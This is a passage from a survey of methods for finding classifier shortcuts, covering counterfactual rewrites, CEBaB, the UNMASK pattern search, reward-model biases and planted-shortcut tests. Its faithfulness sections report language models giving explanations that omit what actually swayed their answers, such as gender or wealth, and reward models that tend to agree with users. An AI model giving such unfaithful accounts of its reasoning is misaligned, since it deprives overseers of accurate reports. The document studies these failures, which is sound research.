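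Using a simplified linear model, Joshi and He calculated that training on the rewrites produces a larger error than training on the originals alone if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal. They measured this signal by the squared distance between the labels' averages.

Their experiments used question answering and sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from the other, not sentiment. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 sentence pairs at a time. When the rewrites only inserted words, the model scored 79.3% on other insertions, compared with 74.9% after ordinary training. But it scored 55.0% on rewrites that added or removed a negation, compared with 69.3% after ordinary training. The model did better on pairs from a different source when the training data contained more types of edit.

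Sentences containing "not" were already more likely to be contradictions in the original data, and the rewrites even strengthened this known shortcut. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7% on pairs that contained a negation but were not contradictions.

For sentence pairs, Joshi and He found that data with rewritten examples had an advantage over ordinary data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had found no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data. Kaushik and colleagues trained on about 3,400 reviews, so their gains on tweets and Yelp reviews might shrink with a larger training set.

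One response is to allow bigger edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model write looser, more varied versions of film reviews, and in some settings these were better training data than the human rewrites. Looser rewrites are less suitable for measuring a concept's effect, because the more a rewrite changes, the harder it is to tell which change affected the prediction.

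### CEBaB: four aspects of a meal

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset for measuring how much a classifier relies on separate aspects of a restaurant review, such as food and service, which reversing the whole verdict can't show. Workers edited 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable, changing one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise) to make it positive, negative or unmentioned. The dataset contains 15,089 texts, including the originals.

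In one example, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets 4 stars. Describing the lobster as terrible lowers the rating to 2, while describing the waiter as friendly raises it to 5. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall star rating. For 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

Because people rated every version, the dataset shows how much each aspect matters to human readers as well as to a classifier. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to predict the star rating, using only one text from each group of related versions so that it couldn't learn the effects by comparing them. The average changes when an aspect went from negative to positive were:

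| Aspect | Change in readers' rating | Change in BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and both rank the aspects in the same order. But BERT responded 45% more strongly than the readers to service and 37% more strongly to ambiance. This is not a shortcut, since service is an appropriate feature. It is closer to the over-reliance on negative emotion in classifiers of abusive language.

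### Explanation methods against a matching baseline

CEBaB's main purpose is to test explanation methods. A method has to predict how a classifier's output will change when one aspect changes, without seeing the rewrite. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and the actual change:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x^{c},\,x^{c'}) \in D} \text{Dist}\big(F(x^{c'}) - F(x^{c}),\; E(x^{c}, c')\big)$$

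Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $E$ is the method's prediction, and $F$ returns one probability per star rating, so each change is a list of numbers.

Abraham and colleagues used three distances to compare the predicted change in a classifier's probabilities with the actual change. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two changes, a second measure compares only their sizes, and Euclidean distance reflects both. Suppose the actual change in the probabilities of "negative", "neutral" and "positive" is (−0.4, 0, +0.4). A method that predicts (−0.2, 0, +0.2) has the right direction, so its cosine distance is 0, but its error on each of the other two measures is 0.28. A method that predicts (+0.4, 0, −0.4) has the right size but the opposite direction, so its cosine distance is 2, the maximum, and its Euclidean distance is 1.13.

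The baseline looks for a real review that resembles the missing rewrite. To estimate what a friendly waiter would do for the lobster review, it picks another review with good food, good decor, good service and no mention of noise, then subtracts the classifier's output for the lobster review from its output for that one. A separate model predicts the aspect labels needed for the search. For BERT, the errors were:

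| Method | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matching baseline | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Average difference between reviews with each label | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Linear model of the aspect labels (S-Learner) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Network retrained to forget the aspect (CausaLM) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
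| Repeated erasure of the aspect's direction (INLP) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Matching had the smallest error in estimating the size of a concept's effect and roughly tied with erasure in estimating its direction. Only the linear model clearly beat matching on the combined measure, and like matching, it uses aspect labels and not BERT's internals. TCAV, which uses BERT's activations, predicted the direction no better than random guessing.

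As Abraham and colleagues point out, the comparison was uneven because matching uses the value the aspect will change to, whereas TCAV and ConceptSHAP don't take into account whether the service will improve or worsen. The matching baseline also suits this task unusually well, since four aspects largely determine a restaurant's rating. Using it to study the effect of Morgan Freeman's name would require pairs of film reviews that agree on everything else that matters, and nobody has a complete list of those factors.

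### When a rewrite changes too much

The error measure treats the human rewrites as the truth, but a rewrite can change more than the intended aspect. One pair in CEBaB consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the same sentence with "loved". Both are edits of ambiance. The workers' majority label for ambiance went from negative to unmentioned, and the readers' rating rose from 1 star to 5. CEBaB counts the whole difference in rating as an effect of ambiance, though the edit changed the reviewer's opinion of the entire visit. Another edit changed "a HOTEL restaurant" to "an extremely loud restaurant", which added noise but also removed the mention of a hotel.

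Different editors also produce different effects. In 176 cases, two rewrites of the same review had the same goal, and most of these pairs differed by at most one star in their majority rating. Abraham and colleagues regard this difference as minor, but one star is about the average effect of changing the service from bad to good. An explanation method could be exactly right about the concept and still have a sizeable error because one editor wrote "friendly waiter" and another wrote "the best waiter in town". Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise, but it doesn't help if most editors make the same unintended change.

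Having several editors rewrite each review would show how much the measured effect depends on the editor. As with swapped names, an auditor also needs a comparison edit that leaves the opinion unchanged, such as rewording the passage about service.

### Generating both versions from the same facts

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid human editors by generating both the original text and its counterfactual. They start with a causal model, a set of equations that calculates each concept's value from the concepts that influence it and random noise. GPT-4o turns these values into a text, following a template and an invented author's background. To create the counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it and generate the text again with the same noise, template and author. They built three datasets this way: job applicants' personal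 statements, interviews with nurses about their risk of workplace violence, and forum posts describing symptoms.

The texts are less natural than restaurant reviews, but their exact origin is known. The effect measured with them is also different from reliance. In the job data, an applicant's gender influences education and work experience, so changing the gender can change those too. A classifier that used only education would still show an effect of gender. An auditor would have to hold the applicant's education and experience fixed to find out whether the classifier responds to gender itself.

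Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. The best one again used matching, and it found similar texts using the activations of a network fine-tuned on the same task. Its average error was 0.34, compared with 0.55 for having a language model rewrite the text. It also ranked two changes correctly by influence 74% of the time, compared with 49% for the language model's rewrites, which is about the same as guessing.

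Earlier work on CEBaB had found the opposite, that language-model rewrites beat matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that CEBaB favours such rewrites because they resemble the human edits that serve as its reference. Matching also had an advantage in the new datasets, because its network learned from texts produced by the same equations. Its lead was much smaller for GPT-4o (0.48 against 0.58), which had no such training, than for a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier (0.16 against 0.50).

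The study also reports that GPT-4o is relatively insensitive to race, gender and age, probably because of its safety training. The evidence for this is mixed, since GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race on the nurse interviews than any of the other four models did. Where it reacted less, a simpler explanation is that the fine-tuned models had learned the invented relationships from about 1,500 examples per dataset and GPT-4o had not.

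### Comparing stated reasons with measured effects

A language model that labels a review can also generate a reason for the label. If the reason is that the reviewer disliked the service, rewriting the comments about the service and labeling the review again shows whether that opinion affected the label. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that asking for an explanation may influence the decision, so the test prompt should request reasons only if the deployed system's prompt does.

 

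*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also questions whether existing faithfulness tests suit a model's explanations of itself. Most of these tests compare what the explanation cites with what changes the model's answer.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 100 times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time and cited skills, traits and age. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, but its explanations never mentioned gender.

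For a systematic test, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions that changed or removed one of them. A concept's effect is how far the model's answers move:

$$CE(C) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{c'}\sum_{y} P(y \mid x_{c'})\,\log\frac{P(y \mid x_{c'})}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Here $y$ runs over the possible answers and $c'$ over the $m$ alternative values of the concept. The effect is 0 if the answers stay the same. Matton and colleagues then measured how often the model's explanations cite each concept, and defined faithfulness as the correlation between these frequencies and the concepts' effects.

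One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o's results were:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The correlation between these columns is −0.50. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model also uses the other questions. GPT-4o almost always answered that the question was undetermined and gave ambiguity as the reason. When the men's wealth was removed from the question, it often chose the one who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made it cautious, but its explanations didn't include this influence.

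Across 30 questions about social stereotypes, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The uncertainty ranges overlap too much for these figures to show which model is most faithful. The method also has trouble with correlated concepts, and GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when editing the questions.

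### Models that rewrite their own input

In another test, the model rewrites the text itself. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used checks of this kind in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* and concluded that faithfulness depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) applied such a test to film reviews and sentence pairs in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. Each model labelled a text, edited it as little as possible to reverse its own label, and then labelled the edited version.

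They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024. Larger models reversed their own labels more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. They also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence for the label. Asking a model to identify its reasons before editing made its explanations look more sensible, since the edits overlapped more with the human markings, but it also made them less faithful, since the edits were less likely to reverse the label.

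A reversed label is limited evidence of why the model chose the original one. A model that relied partly on Freeman's name could reverse its label by changing "dozed off immediately" to "was gripped throughout", and the edit would not show that the name had affected the original label. Larger models may also reverse their labels more often simply because they are better at editing.

### Predicting what a model will do next

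Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, criticise tests that change one concept at a time, because a model's answer may depend on combinations of concepts. They also found that edits written by a language model could produce medically inconsistent patient records. They therefore used pairs of real records that differ in at most two features, such as two heart patients of different ages.

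Their test is whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to the second record. Other language models made the predictions with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

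For 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider couldn't infer from its answer.

In 5% to 15% of cases, however, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the genders were reversed. The smallest models misled the predictors most often, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

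These results are more encouraging than Matton and colleagues' examples, but the two tests measure different things. An explanation can help an observer predict most answers and still omit the one concept an auditor cares about. The records also covered topics such as health, income and moral dilemmas, so the gains may differ for reviews.

### Training models to report what influenced them

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to improve a model's stated reasons directly. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In their example, adding "secretly" to a sentence about Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report changes the apparent motive from helpfulness to taking credit. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion when its answer changed, or for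 leaving it out when the answer stayed the same.

The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.66 for two models with 8 billion parameters, and to 0.69 on a type of question they had not trained on. When the models were trained only to predict whether an insertion would change their answer, they became good at the prediction but still failed to mention the influential words in their explanations.

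The ability to report an influence transferred less well to other kinds of influence. Training on random words made Llama 3.1 somewhat better at reporting that a user's stated opinion had influenced its answer, but it didn't help Qwen3. Training on user opinions didn't help either model report the influence of random words. A model trained to report one kind of influence may therefore still fail to report another, such as an actor's name. The training can also change the model's answers, because ignoring an insertion and reporting no influence earns the same reward as being influenced and reporting it.

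## Finding suspicious patterns in training data and testing whether the model uses them

Swapping a name or rewriting a review tests an existing suspicion. With access to the training data, a developer can instead search for features that predict the label and then test whether the model uses them. But the search also returns features that ought to predict the label.

### Should any single word predict the label?

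*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that no single word should decide the label. It calls a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of one word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every word $x_i$. Most film reviews containing "amazing" are positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so they don't judge a review by that word alone. By this standard, "amazing" is as spurious a cue as the name "Freeman".

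To find words that break the rule, they calculate a z-statistic:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat p$ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and $p_0$ is the share to expect if the word carried no information. Three invented examples, in data with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, show how it works:

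| Word | Occurrences | Share positive | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Freeman" | 1,000 | 90% | 25.3 |
| "of" | 50,000 | 52% | 8.9 |
| A rare name | 4 | 100% | 2.0 |

Ranking words by their share of positive reviews would put the rare name first based on just four reviews, whereas the z-statistic puts it last. In a vocabulary of 28,000 words, some z values will be large by chance, so Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5.

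Collecting more data doesn't remove these correlations. If the people who build a dataset discard a fraction $r$ of the examples in which a word appears with the "wrong" label, the other label's share of the word's remaining examples becomes $1/(2-r)$, regardless of the dataset's size. For $r = 0.2$, that share is 56%. The z-statistic rises from 1.1 for 100 occurrences of the word to 11.1 for 10,000, so more correlations are detectable in larger datasets.

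In SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second follows from the first, even ordinary words such as "for" and "to" had high z values. Gardner and colleagues then gave a trained model inputs of a single word. For each label, the model's probability for that label was 8 to 15 points higher on the 50 words with the highest z than on the 50 with the lowest. They acknowledge that such unnatural inputs may not show how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

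Their rule goes too far for sentiment. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. Yet replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. For "amazing" to carry no information about the label, half of its uses would have to be in negative reviews, and people don't write that way. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word will correlate with the label, and that identifying the correlations that matter requires knowledge of the task.

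The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on the word "amazing" is useful in a system that only has to label reviews accurately, but they object to it in a test of whether a machine understands language.

Balancing every word across the labels wouldn't guarantee that a model understands the text either. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example of four training texts in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the four phrases and call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing all combinations of words as well would leave the model nothing to learn from the data.

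The right test also depends on the kind of feature. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features, such as a director's name, from necessary ones, such as a negation. An invariance test suits only irrelevant features, since removing a "not" should often change the prediction.

### From a pattern to a test of reliance

*UNMASK*, a pipeline from August 2026, automates both the search and the test:

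1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training texts in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether a review contains "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful".
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each line of code matches its description. GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones, and the program merges near-duplicates.
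3. The program runs every test on all 5,000 texts. A pattern survives if it has a statistically significant association with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking. The ten highest-scoring patterns go forward.
4. The program looks at texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often on these texts, the pattern goes to the last stage.
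5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and the program measures how the classifier's probability changes.

Step 3 measures association with an odds ratio. In MNLI, another set of sentence pairs, 53% of the pairs with a negation in the second sentence are contradictions, so the odds are 1.13 to 1. Among the other pairs, about 28% are contradictions, so the odds are 0.40 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore about 2.9, which is above the pipeline's minimum of 1.5.

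The edits in step 5 produce counterfactual texts, which must lose the pattern but keep the label. The program reruns the Python test to confirm that the pattern is gone, and Qwen labels the edited text without seeing the intended label. The shift is the mean change, across the edited texts, in the classifier's probability for the label that the pattern predicts. The pipeline counts the classifier as relying on the pattern if the shift is a drop of more than 3 percentage points and is statistically significant.

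### Results on sentence pairs

The search found ten patterns in MNLI. The last stage confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Five of the ten were:

| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | BERT's shift (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
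| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first sentence, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradicts | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

It is unknown whether BERT relies on the pattern in the last row. BERT's shift was larger than for the confirmed pattern in the row above, but the test failed because it had only 27 pairs. The researchers calculated that a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting an effect like the one they measured. *UNMASK* is right that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, but this row, which it presents as evidence, is a poor example.

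RoBERTa is a better example. Edits using three patterns that predict contradiction shifted its probabilities by less than 3 points, but shifted BERT's by 7 to 10 points.

Some of the shifts may come from flawed edits. A reviewer who checked 50 edited sentence pairs found that 5 had not fully kept their label, for instance because GPT-4o had softened "never" to "rarely". Even an accurate model should then assign a lower probability to contradiction. If one edit in ten had this flaw and each flawed edit lowered the probability by 60 points, the average would fall by 6 points without any shortcut. Flawed edits probably don't explain the three patterns that affected only BERT, since RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed on the same edited pairs.

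The reliance on shared words agrees with earlier results from HANS, but how serious it is depends on the test. Joshi and colleagues found that a large RoBERTa model was right on 56.2% of the HANS pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, compared with 93.6% of similar MNLI pairs with many shared words. HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, so some of its difficulty has nothing to do with shared words.

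### Identity terms in CivilComments

CivilComments is a collection of comments on news articles that crowd workers rated for toxicity. Hateful comments often name the group they attack, so a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as toxic. According to *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), such classifiers penalise neutral and even anti-racist comments.

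*UNMASK* found ten patterns here. Six contain identity terms, such as religious words, names of racial groups and terms for sexual orientation. Together they cover six of the eight identities that the dataset's annotators marked, all except "male" and "female", even though the search had no access to those annotations. A seventh concerns racism and sexism as topics. The other three are frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot" and "stupid".

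Both BERT and RoBERTa relied on all ten patterns, and for BERT the shifts ranged from −24 to −67 points. The largest shift was for insults, which are hard to call a shortcut because an insult is a good reason to label a comment toxic. The shifts for identity terms are probably overstated, because if a comment contained both a religious word and an insult, GPT-4o was instructed to remove both, and the pipeline attributed the whole shift to each pattern. A stricter test on BERT, which removed one pattern and kept the others, still confirmed nine of the ten.

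The evidence about "you" is cleaner for large language models. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 label comments from the same collection. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Yue and Vance then replaced "you" with "they" in a sample of harmless replies from deep in discussion threads, which lowered the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. Since the edit changes little else, the pronouns themselves must account for most of that difference.

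The pipeline can also use its patterns to repair a classifier. The researchers grouped the training comments by whether they contained each pattern and whether they were toxic, took equal numbers from each group, and retrained BERT's last layer on this balanced set. They then measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of the eight identities, making 16 groups. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% in the worst group using identity labels from human annotators.

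BERT's worst group before retraining was toxic comments mentioning Christians, so this improvement means that it missed less abuse there, not that it raised fewer false alarms about innocent comments. Most comments in the collection are harmless, and retraining on equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones would make BERT more likely to call any comment toxic. Much of the gain also didn't depend on the new patterns, since single words that the researchers chose with a simpler statistic and passed through the same filter raised the worst group to 68.2%.

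A different retraining method, which also uses a simple model of the shortcuts, gave clearer evidence about identity terms. For all eight identities, BERT was more accurate on non-toxic comments and less accurate on toxic ones when retrained with *UNMASK*'s patterns than with patterns found by simpler methods. This is the expected effect of weakening the link between identity and toxicity, but it also means that BERT missed more abuse.

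A worst-group accuracy therefore means little unless the group is named. A classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) had its lowest CivilComments accuracy, 44.0%, on non-toxic comments mentioning Black people. Its errors there were of the opposite kind, because it labelled non-toxic comments as toxic.

Differences in error rates between groups can also come from the test data. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that GLM, a large language model, wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. When the sentences were the same for every group, the differences in false alarms mostly disappeared, but the differences in missed hate speech remained.

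### The zero on sentiment

In film reviews, the search again returned ten patterns for each of two datasets, SST-2 (single sentences) and IMDB (whole reviews). Each pattern was a list of sentiment words or close to one. For example, one checked for "bad", "worst" or "terrible", and 75% of the IMDB reviews that matched it were negative. Only 5 patterns on SST-2 and 8 on IMDB occurred often enough to test. BERT relied on none of them, with average shifts of 0.26 and 0.67 points.

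*UNMASK* gives two explanations that are hard to reconcile. The main text says that sentiment words correlate with the label because they are what the task measures, in which case a good classifier should use them. But an appendix says that BERT has "learned to ignore" these correlations.

The edits can't show that BERT ignores the words. A classifier could simply count words of praise, adding 2 to the gap between its logits for each one. It would give "an excellent film" a gap of 2, or an 88% probability of being positive. An editor who has to remove "excellent" but keep the sentence positive can most easily write "a marvellous film". The Python test then returns false, but the correct label and the classifier's 88% stay the same. The shift is zero, even though the classifier only counts words of praise. Deleting "excellent" would have lowered the probability to 50%.

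The researchers anticipated this problem and told GPT-4o, in instructions printed in an appendix, that swapping in a synonym from outside the list is not a valid edit. But the two automatic checks don't enforce this rule, since one only reruns the Python test and the other only checks the label. The human reviewer audited 50 sentence pairs and 50 CivilComments texts, but no film reviews. In the paper's worked example, from MNLI, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The edit counted as removing the negation because the Python test looks for "can't" but not for "cannot".

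Even strict edits might have produced small shifts on IMDB. Its reviews average 231 tokens, so other words of praise usually remain after an edit. The gap then shrinks only a little, which hardly changes a probability that is already close to 100%. Measuring the change in the gap itself would avoid this.

In another experiment, the researchers erased directions associated with the eight IMDB patterns from BERT's activations, and its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. This drop doesn't establish whether BERT uses the patterns either, because the same directions probably also encode the review's overall sentiment.

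The zero does show that BERT's predictions barely depend on the exact words in the lists as long as the opinion stays the same. A classifier that recognised "excellent" but none of its synonyms would have failed. To find out whether the test can detect word counting, the researchers could run the same edits through a linear classifier that only adds up word weights. If that classifier also scored zero, BERT's result would not be evidence that it does more than add up word weights.

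The zero also doesn't mean that BERT has no shortcuts in film reviews, because no irrelevant feature was tested. If Freeman's name appeared in 1% of reviews, a batch of 40 would contain it 0.4 times on average, so GPT-4o would rarely see it often enough to propose it. Counting how often the name appears in positive reviews would work better. If 45 of the 50 Freeman reviews in a sample of 5,000 were positive, the z-statistic would be 5.7, above Gardner and colleagues' threshold. The sentiment results also come from a single training run of one model.

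### Surface patterns in preference data

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. The reward model learns from examples in which people or automatic checks rated one answer above another. If the higher-rated answers were usually longer, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores.

*UNMASK* searched for such patterns in RewardBench 2, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built to test reward models. Most of its prompts come with one chosen answer and three rejected ones. Some of the patterns were:

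| Part of the benchmark | Pattern in the answer | Predicts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Safety | Refusal of a request for personal information | Chosen | 161 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
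| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties (several correct answers) | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

In the sixth part, on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns was significant.

The researchers say that the pipeline recovered known biases of reward models. However, they ran only the search and the statistics, without testing any reward model, and RewardBench 2 is not training data. The length patterns also contradict the known bias towards longer answers, because here the longer answers lose.

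The benchmark's construction explains some of the patterns. For each Safety prompt, Malik and colleagues combined one answer that refuses with three that comply, so an apology is a sign of the correct answer by design. For Focus, they produced the three rejected answers by having a language model alter the prompt slightly, which may have made those answers longer. The patterns still matter because a reward model could do well on Focus partly by preferring short answers.

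*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models directly by adding a user's own suggestion to prompts for which the model had scored the right answer highest. All five showed a statistically significant tendency to agree with the user. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated possible biases from 50 pairs of answers that one reward model had scored, then filtered them with counterfactual tests. Six biases remained, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

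Length can also be a legitimate signal, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two ways of making reward models less sensitive to length lowered their overall accuracy and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. The paper also warns that suppressing one surface feature can push training towards others that correlate with it, such as a confident tone. A large preference dataset such as Skywork would be a better place to search for patterns that reward models might pick up. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) measured length and other surface features in 74,508 Skywork pairs.

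### Patterns that the search can't express

*UNMASK* can find only patterns that a line of Python can test, and it acknowledges missing shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning. For example, it would probably miss a classifier that treated every review of a war film as positive, unless a short list of words happened to identify war films. It also acknowledges that an edit can't hold everything else in a text fixed, and that removing several patterns together gives only an upper bound on each one's effect.

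The choice of language model also affects the search. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the new model proposed nine of the ten original MNLI patterns, but its top ten left out two that compare the two sentences in a pair. The researchers did not repeat the reliance tests with this model.

The pipeline needs no human labels, but it can't determine which patterns are inappropriate. It prompts GPT-4o for patterns that are not essential to the task, but the results still included "excellent" for sentiment and "idiot" for toxicity. A person who knows the task has to read the final list and decide which patterns the classifier should be allowed to use.

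## Planting a known shortcut to test the inspection methods

*UNMASK* found that BERT used none of the suspected shortcuts in film reviews, but nobody could check this result because nobody knows which shortcuts BERT has. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut themselves. They add to the training data a feature that predicts the label, train a classifier, confirm that it relies on the feature, and then test which inspection methods find it. Lu and Datta applied the same principle to symbol sequences, but researchers can also plant a shortcut in real reviews.

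### Planted tokens

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used four attribution methods to score the words of a film-review sentence that mentions Eastwood. For the same BERT classifier, one method scored "eastwood" highest in the sentence, two scored it lowest and the fourth scored it in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on famous names couldn't have known which method to trust.

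They compared the methods with this protocol:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single token that determines the label.
2. Copy some real texts, insert the shortcut at random positions and set each copy's label to match the shortcut, whatever the text says. Add the copies to the training data, which makes it 20% larger. Build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on this mixture and another of the same design on the original data.
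4. Check that the model trained on the mixture labels nearly all of the planted test set correctly, and that the other model does no better than chance.
5. Score the tokens of the planted texts with each attribution method.
6. Measure how close the planted tokens come to the top of each ranking.

Step 4 establishes what the inspection methods should find. Models trained on the mixture labelled at least 99.7% of the planted texts correctly, while models trained on the original data scored 50% on them. A planted text's sentiment is unrelated to its label, so only the planted tokens can account for the difference. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) takes a similar precaution by reassigning labels to weaken the original features, because a model that can do well without a planted feature may ignore it.

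Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut, using special tokens that never occur in the original texts:

- **Single token:** one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label only if a further special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the label depends on which comes first.

The two-token types imitate natural shortcuts such as the rating "3 out of 10", in which "3" means little by itself. For these types, the researchers also put just one of the two tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token predicted the label on its own.

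### Rankings that change with the settings

If a text contains $k$ planted tokens, a method's precision is the share of them among its $k$ highest-scoring tokens, averaged over the test set $D$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap \text{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM on short film-review sentences, full IMDb reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Some of the results for the short sentences were:

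| Method and settings | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
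| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
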